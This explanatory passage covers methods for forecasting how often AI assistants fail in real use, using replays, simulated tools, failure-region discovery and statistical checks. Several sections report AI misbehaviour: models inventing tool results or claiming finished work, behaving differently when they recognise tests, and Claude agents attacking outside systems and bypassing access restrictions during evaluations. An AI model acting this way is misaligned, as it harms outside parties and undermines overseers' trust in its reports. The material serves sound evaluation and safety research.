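The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out conversations with attached files, conversations from business customers, and conversations in products that other companies build on its models, so the results don't directly cover an assistant like the airline's.

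For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of bad behaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 was the judge.

The researchers compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. They also compared them with the simple guess that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

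Replays were good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Across three changes of model, the real rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

That comparison slightly overstates the replays' advantage. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, which no model had produced on that test. The test therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the replays were right in nine out of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Also, nine of the 13 cases come from releases that the researchers studied when the outcomes already existed.

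Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much worse. These are five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
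|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of three.

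The researchers had registered in advance how they would decide whether replays beat the no-change guess. They used a log loss, which scores a forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. For a forecast p and a real rate r, it is

loss = −(r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p))

and lower is better. On this measure, the replays did slightly worse on average than the guess (p = 0.66 in a test of whether they were better). They won in 11 of the 20 categories. Their large win on tool results almost exactly cancelled their large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

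Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a guess of no change hard to improve on. The replays came closer than that guess in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. But selecting categories because their rates changed is bound to make a guess of no change look bad, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The result supports using replays to warn of large changes, but gives little reason to prefer their exact figures to last month's.

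The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The researchers later found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, and they corrected it. The error had made the replays look slightly more accurate than the no-change guess.

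Replays can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, run afterwards on a simulated release, would have caught it before the model was released. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common failure. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of failure.

### Where the errors came from

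A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use or because people start asking different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and conversations are the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed and real failure rates must come from the replay conditions. The difference between GPT-5.4's failure rates when replayed on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's measures the effect of the changed conversations.

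Imperfect replay conditions caused the largest errors. With perfect conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the replays with different software from that used to serve users. They say they have since fixed this.

An airline could easily make this kind of error when it replays the message from the man who missed his outbound flight at 07:10 and wants to know whether he still has his return flight. If the software gives the new model today's date instead of the date of the conversation, the model will tell him that the 24-hour deadline passed weeks ago, and the judge will record a failure that no passenger would have experienced.

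The airline can look for such problems before release by replaying the *old* model on its own recent conversations. Suppose the old model's failure rate is 1.85% in real use but 2.6% in replay, and the new model's is 2.1% in replay. It is fairer to compare the new model's rate with 2.6%, because both models faced the same replay conditions, and this comparison suggests that the new model is better. Comparing it with 1.85% would make the new model look worse.

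OpenAI's predictions of whether failure rates would rise or fall also compared one replay with another, which probably helps explain why they were more accurate than its predictions of the rates themselves. For harassment, the replays found about 37 failures per 100,000 replies for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the real rates were 56 and 63. An error that affects both models in the same way distorts each rate but mostly cancels out when the two are compared.

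Changes in what people asked mattered less in these releases, but they still mattered. A single model's failure rates often varied more from week to week than failure rates changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay. The airline might do better still by forecasting each slice separately, then combining the rates for an ordinary day or for a storm.

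Two limits would remain even with perfect replay conditions. First, the same judge grades the replays and the real replies, so a good forecast predicts what the judge will flag. If the judge overlooks missing deadlines, it will do so in both sets, and the forecast will still look accurate. Second, to detect dishonest behaviour, the judge also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become harder to follow in future models.

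Replays miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even 200,000 replays without a failure couldn't rule out a rate that low. Replays also miss failures involving new features, because old conversations contain no requests to use them.

### A public version with WildChat

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Volunteers shared these chats between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

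Researchers replayed about 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models and compared the predicted failure rates with the real ones. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. In the main study, predictions based on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

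This accuracy is surprisingly good for predictions based on conversations two or three years old, but a factor of three is a wide margin for a buyer. A forecast of 1% could mean a real rate of 0.3% or 3%. WildChat's conversations also came from users of OpenAI's models, and nobody has shown that they predict other companies' failure rates equally well.

Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as misreporting tool results or promising to work in the background. The errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since nearly all the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. Still, short chats from 2023 contain few long tasks with tools, so a model has little opportunity to fail at them.

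Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat messages to rank 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking from Petri, the automated auditor that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

That is odd, because one method uses everyday chat and the other uses invented scenarios about topics such as deception and evading oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A model's behaviour in everyday conversations may indicate how safe it is more broadly, including in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, in which case neither ranking is very informative about rare, serious misbehaviour.

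The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, so a buyer should be cautious about treating a good rank on either test as evidence about rare disasters. The agreement also doesn't show that Petri predicts how often models fail in real use, because it is only between two rankings and doesn't involve real failure rates.

An OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with a different judge and got almost the same order, but that judge was also OpenAI's. The match with Petri, which Anthropic developed, is better evidence against strong favouritism.

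### When a model recognises a test

Replays also look more like real use than invented tests do, so evaluation awareness is less likely to distort the results. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. The airline can't correct for this by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know whether the measured failure rate is too high or too low.

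Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways, none of them fully satisfactory.

Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes tests from real use by asking it to classify transcripts as one or the other. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would detect unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Their score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 746 transcripts, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

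Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives a lower bound on how often the model notices a test, because it may notice without writing it down. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning make such remarks less than 1% of the time.

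Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can also train a simple classifier on it to separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such classifiers could do this in every model examined. But test prompts differ from ordinary chat in many ways, and detecting exam-like wording in a model's activity doesn't show that the model has concluded anything from that wording.

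Williams and colleagues applied the first two methods to GPT-5.2. They also counted *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring the model:

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
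| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conventional test as a test, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it took for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so those judgements weren't entirely wrong.

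The match between replays and real use is impressive, but the comparison was easy because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, a different model would have written the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Regenerating up to the last nine messages didn't remove the effect. Their study covered models from three companies, so the effect may be weaker between two versions from the same company than for an airline that switches suppliers.

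How much recognition changes behaviour is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings, and a finding by Knecht and colleagues that stated awareness has a limited effect. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to awareness changed how safely a model behaved. The effect seems to depend on the model and on what the test is about. It probably matters little for the airline's most common failures, since a model that misreads a fare rule will tend to misread it in a test as well. It matters more when the airline tests whether an agent will hide a mistake.

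Developers now publish such measurements when they release a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often the model remarks on being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. Beam made such remarks at about the same rate as in real traffic in every group of tests except the jailbreak tests, and much less often than another model, Inkling 1T. The report adds that silence is not evidence that the model is unaware. A low rate is therefore a good sign that the tests look natural, but only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

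### Agents that can act on the world

Suppose the new assistant can pay refunds itself. If the airline replays last month's conversations with the live booking system connected, the assistant will pay last month's refunds a second time. If the airline disconnects the booking system, the assistant's first lookup will fail and the replay will no longer resemble real use. Every test of an agent involves some version of this trade-off, because a more realistic test environment also lets failures do more damage.

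In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that believes it is being tested can therefore be wrong, and what it writes may not reflect what it believes. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, but now says that claim was too strong.

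Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a sealed simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, this time correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. For that reason, and because the automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, the figures may overstate how often they would act this way against a real company. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem.

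In other cases, models had been given access on purpose. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute switched on network access for a test of Claude Mythos 5, which then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute found no resulting harm.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

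That decision protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less realistic. An agent that will work on the live web is now tested elsewhere, so the test can't show how it handles a page that changed that morning. A less drastic measure is to monitor the agent for dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes a leak less harmful, but only if the classifier recognises it.

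Simulated tools offer a way to keep more of the realism. When the agent under test looks something up or changes a file, a second language model writes the result that the real tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to an agent running on GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. They gave the simulating model four aids:

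- the original conversation, so that an identical request gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can safely run commands
- a searchable record of past requests and results
- read-only access to network services

To measure how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. This is stronger evidence because the method is meant to predict those rates.

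The 49.5% should be treated with some caution. The simulator and the model that tried to detect it both ran on GPT-5.4, and a stronger detector might notice things that GPT-5.4 misses. The researchers also used only tasks for which they had the full code. Read-only access is still a connection to the outside world, so someone has to check that the restriction holds.

The airline could build a simpler version from the copy of the booking system that its red-team testers used. It would load the bookings as they stood on the day of each conversation and replace the refund tool with one that records the request and returns a confirmation. Staff could then check whether the airline owed the money. The copy would work well as long as the new assistant did roughly what the old one did. If the new assistant tried to split a refund between two cards, which the old one had never done, the simulated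 tool might confirm a request that the real system would have rejected.

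## From single failures to the regions where a model fails

The airline now has failures from its evaluation set, red-team testers, spot checks and replays. A list of them is of limited use for future conversations, because no passenger will repeat a past case exactly. A general statement such as "the assistant fails when it needs three lookups to find the fare rule" is more useful because it also covers untested cases, but this makes it easier to get wrong.

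### Chance errors, repeatable errors and regions

A *chance error* is one the assistant usually avoids when it receives the same message again. A *repeatable error* recurs on the same message but may not occur on any other, for example when a misprint in one booking causes it. In a *failure region*, the assistant fails more often on new cases that share some property than on cases without it.

Reruns separate chance errors from repeatable ones, as they did for partly used tickets. But they all use the same case, so the airline needs new cases to find out whether a failure belongs to a region.

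Errors that occur only occasionally can also form a failure region. The red-team testers found a refund in the wrong currency, and the error recurred in only one of 20 reruns. Suppose the assistant makes this mistake in 5% of conversations about foreign bookings and never in any others. Foreign bookings are then a failure region, even though a single rerun of any one case will usually pass. The airline should check what its rarely recurring failures have in common before discarding them.

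### Changing one feature at a time

The testers' most serious finding was that when two passengers share a booking and one misses the outbound flight, the assistant says that both return flights are safe. To find out which part of the case matters, the team changes one feature, works out the right answer again, and runs the new version 20 times. Suppose these are the results:

| Change to the original case | Failures in 20 runs |
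|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Different wording | 20 |
| Different route and date | 19 |
| Three passengers instead of two | 20 |
| One passenger | 1 |
| Two passengers, with each one's fare rule copied into the booking | 2 |

The assistant seems to fail when it needs three lookups to find the fare rule. When one person travels alone, the booking names the rule. When several people share a booking, the assistant has to go from the booking to the passenger's ticket, from the ticket to the fare, and from the fare to the rule. The first five rows alone suggest that it can't handle shared bookings, but the last row shows that it can handle two passengers when it doesn't need those lookups.

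The team can test this explanation on cases that don't involve shared bookings or missed flights. Fares clerks write 30 new cases that need three lookups, such as a seat refund on a ticket that the passenger has exchanged twice, and 30 similar cases that need only one. If the assistant fails 12 of the three-lookup cases and one of the others, "three lookups" describes the region well. If it fails one of each, the problem is probably confined to shared bookings.

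Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause when a case contains two features that are each enough to make the assistant fail. The assistant still fails after either one is removed, so both look harmless. It therefore helps to also add the suspected cause to cases the assistant gets right. *TRUE* (2026) describes an automated method that inserts a suspected cause into problems the model solved, removes it from problems the model failed, and recomputes the correct answers where the change affects them.

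### Searching for slices

This kind of exploration takes hours for each failure, and the red-team log alone contains 200. *Slice discovery* starts instead from a large set of marked cases. A person or program lists properties that the cases may have, and the cases that share a property form a slice. The person or program then compares the failure rate inside each slice with the rate outside it and ranks the slices.

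Ranking by failure rate alone gives poor results. Suppose the airline marks 400 cases about partly used tickets and finds 80 failures:

| Slice | Cases | Failures inside | Failure rate inside | Failure rate outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid with a voucher | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 19.1% |
| Needs three lookups | 60 | 36 | 60.0% | 12.9% |

The voucher slice comes first, but it accounts for only five failures and is so small that chance could have produced much of the gap. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, an early search program for data in tables that addresses this problem. Slice Finder accepts a slice only if the gap is both statistically significant and large compared with the spread of the individual results. It lists the slices that pass, starting with those that take the fewest conditions to describe and putting larger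 slices before smaller ones.

Photographs and free text have no columns to search. *Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), instead turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. It groups inputs that lie close together and have similar errors, then describes each group in words. One such group had already been found in programs that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. The programs had learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, so they often missed patients who had not yet been treated. Across 1,235 test settings where the groups with high error rates were known in advance, Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

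Language models can now propose the properties themselves. *EvalTree* (2025) produces a "weakness profile", a list of plain-language descriptions of what a model does badly. The length of the list depends partly on how poor a result the user chooses to count as a weakness. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sort errors from 83 models on 35 datasets by source. They point out that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from a formatting problem, a calculation error or a faulty question.

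### Programs that choose the next case

The methods described so far search a fixed set of results. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) writes new questions as it goes. It starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. A language model can then write a question on a topic unlike those already tried (a broad search) or slightly alter a question, for example by replacing a name (a local search). The question-writing model can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer, and a judge model marks the tested model's reply.

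ProbeLLM decides which earlier question to build on by giving each candidate a score:

score = share of its variants that failed + β × √(ln(tries at the parent question) / tries at this one)

The first term is larger for questions whose variants the model often fails, and the second is larger for questions with few tries. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent question has had 12 tries. A question with six failures in ten tries scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. A question with one failure in two tries scores 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06, so ProbeLLM tries the second question next.

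After the search, ProbeLLM groups the failures by what the question asked and what went wrong. It gives a language model a few typical failures from each group and some from the group's edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly, and these pairs help show where the region stops. For the airline, one such pair would be a shared booking that fails and a nearly identical single booking that passes.

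Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B's failures formed 19 groups, compared with four when they used only its failures on the existing benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.2's failures formed ten groups, also compared with four. For the five models with published figures, about a third to a half of the cases fitted into no group.

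The models failed between 31% and 90% of the generated questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Like red-team results, these figures don't show how often the models fail in use. They also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% on average when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong, since human reviewers judged only about 94% of the answer keys they checked to be correct.

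*Active slice discovery* uses a person's judgement sparingly. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 saying that Montreal is further north than London. The model may treat cold places as northern. A program could look for a similar case and ask a person whether it belongs with the first. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered "South" when asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south. Each of the person's answers helps the program recognise the slice, and the program then picks another case to ask about.

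Zhang and colleagues tried this on online comments from a dataset used to train toxicity detectors, representing each comment by the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. The best strategies were to request labels for the comments on which the program was least certain. For the slice of comments that readers had marked "disagree", the program reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Slices defined by words such as "female" or "Christian" needed only a few hundred labels, but a simpler version of the program barely improved on the "disagree" and "sad" slices with fewer than 1,000 labels.

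These slices existed in the data before the experiment began, so the results show that a program can learn to recognise a known slice with few resources, but not that it can find an unknown one. The 85.8% measures how well the program sorts comments into the slice, not how often a language model fails on those comments.

### Why a long search finds patterns that aren't there

Suppose the airline's 100 cases about partly used tickets contain 20 failures, and half of the cases mention a weekday. If weekdays have nothing to do with the failures, about ten should fall in each half. But chance alone will produce a split of at least 15 to 5, in either direction, about 2.3% of the time. A 15 to 5 split would mean failure rates of 30% and 10%, which looks like a clear finding.

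If the airline checks 40 unrelated properties of this kind, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is 1 − 0.977⁴⁰, or about 60%. Checking combinations raises the chance further, because 40 properties form 780 pairs. Chung and colleagues give a similar calculation for ordinary significance tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

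Even when the model does fail more often in the worst-looking slice, chance has probably exaggerated the gap, just as the luckiest of the airline's 20 versions looked better than it was. The airline should not use the failure rate from the search to estimate the region's true rate.

### JANUS

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which patterns to report. It doesn't look for explanations itself. It has five steps:

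1. **Fix the properties.** The auditor writes down a list of yes/no properties, such as "needs three lookups", before seeing the errors in the cases under study. Errors from other cases may suggest properties.
2. **Split the cases.** One part is for discovery, and the auditor holds the other back.
3. **Measure the gaps.** For each property, the auditor subtracts the error rate outside the slice from the rate inside it, using only the discovery cases.
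4. **Make decoys and set a threshold.** A program shuffles a property's yes/no labels among the cases, keeping the number of each. The result is a decoy, a property that can be related to the errors only by chance. The program makes 100 or 200 decoys and measures their gaps too. It then chooses the smallest gap at which the estimated share of false patterns is at most 10%.
5. **Check the survivors.** The auditor measures each remaining property on the held-out cases. JANUS confirms it only if the gap points the same way and is at least ten percentage points, with enough cases on both sides.

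The estimate in the fourth step is

estimated false share = (number of properties / number of decoys) × decoys that pass / properties that pass

Suppose we test ten properties and 200 decoys. At a threshold of 15 points, eight properties and 30 decoys pass. We would expect about 10/200 × 30 = 1.5 of the eight properties to pass by chance, or 19%, which is too many. At 25 points, six properties and eight decoys pass. The number expected to pass by chance falls to 0.4 of the six, or 7%, so the six go on to the held-out check.

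Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on 160 questions, half of which they had deliberately made harder. For each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a project's renewal code in a document full of linked tables. The easier questions needed one lookup, from project to code. The harder ones needed three, from project to vendor, from vendor to subsidiary, and from subsidiary to code. The model got 7.5% of the easier questions wrong and 65% of the harder ones. In one case it answered with the vendor's key, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

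JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. Five of the six involved long chains, alone or combined with something else, so they are better read as one region. For example, the model failed 72.5% of the long chains that started from a staff badge instead of a project, which added two lookups, and 57.5% of the other long chains. With 40 questions in each group, chance could explain that difference.

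In the sixth pattern, the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the ends of the tables. This finding is less secure. When Repantis and colleagues divided the same results in 200 different ways, it passed only 144 times, while the long-chain property passed every time.

JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model missed 66 of 150 questions, and none of seven properties passed the first threshold. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, the model missed 59 of 115 questions, and none of 41 properties passed. SliceLine, an ordinary search program, found a group of LongBench questions with a 93% error rate. In a separate analysis of the same answers, the most promising property had a gap of 36 points on the discovery cases but only five on the held-out ones.

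### How JANUS compares with standard tests, and what it misses

A *permutation test* is an established statistical method that does the same job as the decoys. It calculates how often randomly reassigning a property's labels would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value. To allow for many tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With ten properties and a 10% target, the limit is 1% for the smallest p-value, 2% for the second, and so on. The method accepts every property up to and including the last one in the ranking that meets its limit.

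With the same held-out check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties as JANUS and, like JANUS, nothing on the public benchmarks. It also produced fewer false alarms. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any pattern they found was false. JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of the shuffles, depending on the test, and Benjamini–Hochberg in 1.4% to 1.6%. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench cut JANUS's rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

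So the airline might as well use the standard test. It should keep the rest of JANUS, which means fixing the list in advance and checking the selected entries on cases that weren't used to select them.

Both methods can miss real regions when there are few cases. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of the same sizes as their own, with one real pattern among unrelated properties, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it. The error rate outside the slice was 40%:

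| Size of the test | True gap of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 cases, 10 properties | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| 150 cases, 7 properties | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| 115 cases, 41 properties | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

Finding nothing on MuSiQue and LongBench is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no weak spots there. The model could have several regions with error rates 15 points above the rest, and JANUS would probably have missed them all.

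Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for how many held-out cases a real pattern needs. For an 80% chance of passing the ten-point check, it comes to

n ≈ 0.71 × (variance inside / share of cases inside + variance outside / share outside) / (true gap − 0.10)²

where each variance is p(1 − p), as in the standard error. A 15-point gap above a 40% error rate, on a property that half the cases have, needs about 275 held-out cases. The airline's position is easier because its assistant rarely fails elsewhere. If it fails 20% of partly used tickets and 1.5% of everything else, and a quarter of the cases are partly used tickets, about 65 held-out cases are enough. The discovery step needs cases of its own. No number of cases will make JANUS reliably confirm a true gap below ten points, which would be a serious limitation for an airline that cares about the difference between 1% and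 5%. It would have to choose a lower minimum before looking at the results.

Passing all these checks still doesn't reveal the cause. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model at the Chinese company Baidu whose score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a mistake in the training setup had stopped it from learning when to end a reply. Correcting the mistake raised the score from 25 to 66, higher than before the further training, with no change to the training data. They found the cause by sorting cases by the form of answer required as well as by task. The obvious label for the region, "reasoning", would have pointed to the wrong problem. Similarly, an airline that labelled its region "missed flights" might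 rewrite its instructions about missed flights when the real problem was the lookups.

### Regions that match no human category

JANUS can test only the properties on its list, and the people who write the list may not think of the right one. Fares clerks, for example, would suggest routes, fare types and numbers of passengers, but probably not the order of verbs and adverbs in a message.

Yet in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that grammatical patterns can affect a model's answers. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of word types. They trained OLMo 2 models on facts, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got 94% of the facts right in the familiar pattern and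 40% when the sentence used another subject area's pattern. They also found signs of the same dependence on grammar in models without this special training, including GPT-4o. They could detect it because they changed wording, meaning and grammar separately, much as the airline's team changed one feature of a booking at a time.

Grouping cases by their embeddings can find such regions without anyone proposing them first, but somebody then has to say what the cases in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed 15 people 40 groups of photographs in which a program had failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe the kinds of photographs on which it fails. They then checked each description against new photographs that matched it. People were right more often with groups from Domino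 and a similar method than with randomly chosen errors. But people often described the same group differently, and a description that fitted more of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct.

That last result makes sense because the groups contained mostly errors. Suppose 15 of 20 failures in one of the airline's groups mention a child. If three quarters of all such conversations mention a child, this is no evidence that mentioning one makes failure more likely. Finding a real pattern requires comparing the failures with conversations in which the assistant succeeded.

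*CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for images, favours small groups of cases with a single kind of failure, because a large group can hide several. Small groups are also easier to describe, but they contain fewer cases, so real gaps are harder to confirm.

The airline can test whether a region exists even if nobody can describe it. A program trained to recognise conversations in the region, perhaps through active slice discovery, can sort new conversations into those inside and outside it. Staff can then mark a random sample of each without knowing which is which. If the model fails far more often on the conversations inside, the region is real. But without a description, the airline will find it harder to guess the cause, and harder to notice if the program starts to sort conversations differently because passengers have begun to write about something new.

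### Whether a region survives a new model

Finding and confirming a region where a model fails takes weeks, and the supplier may replace the model a few months later. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of several models the same instructions for judging how relevant a text is to a search. They counted how many judgements went from right to wrong with each update.

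Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini changed 28.0% of judgements from right to wrong with one set of instructions. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's correct judgements. But overall accuracy fell by about 21 points from about 58%, which is possible only if the 28.0% is a share of all judgements. The new model therefore got wrong nearly half of what the old one had got right. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash changed only 2.3% of judgements from right to wrong. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 changed 6.7% from right to wrong, even though overall accuracy rose sharply.

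Yu and colleagues had a language model classify the new errors that appeared as Gemini Flash changed, and the errors weren't spread evenly. With one set of instructions, 31% came from giving too much weight to a single aspect of the text. With a more elaborate set, 18% were cases where Gemini Flash's reasoning was sound but its score contradicted that reasoning. A new model can therefore fail in new regions, which depend on the instructions as well as on the model.

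Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a small open model's low confidence in a correct answer predicts that an update will make that answer wrong. They compared answers that became wrong with answers that stayed correct, and measured how often the old model had been less confident in the one that became wrong. Chance would give 50%. For five updates within model families, the figure was 74% to 84% on a multiple-choice test but only 44% to 64% on a small programming test. Retesting only the cases where the old model had low confidence would therefore miss many new errors.

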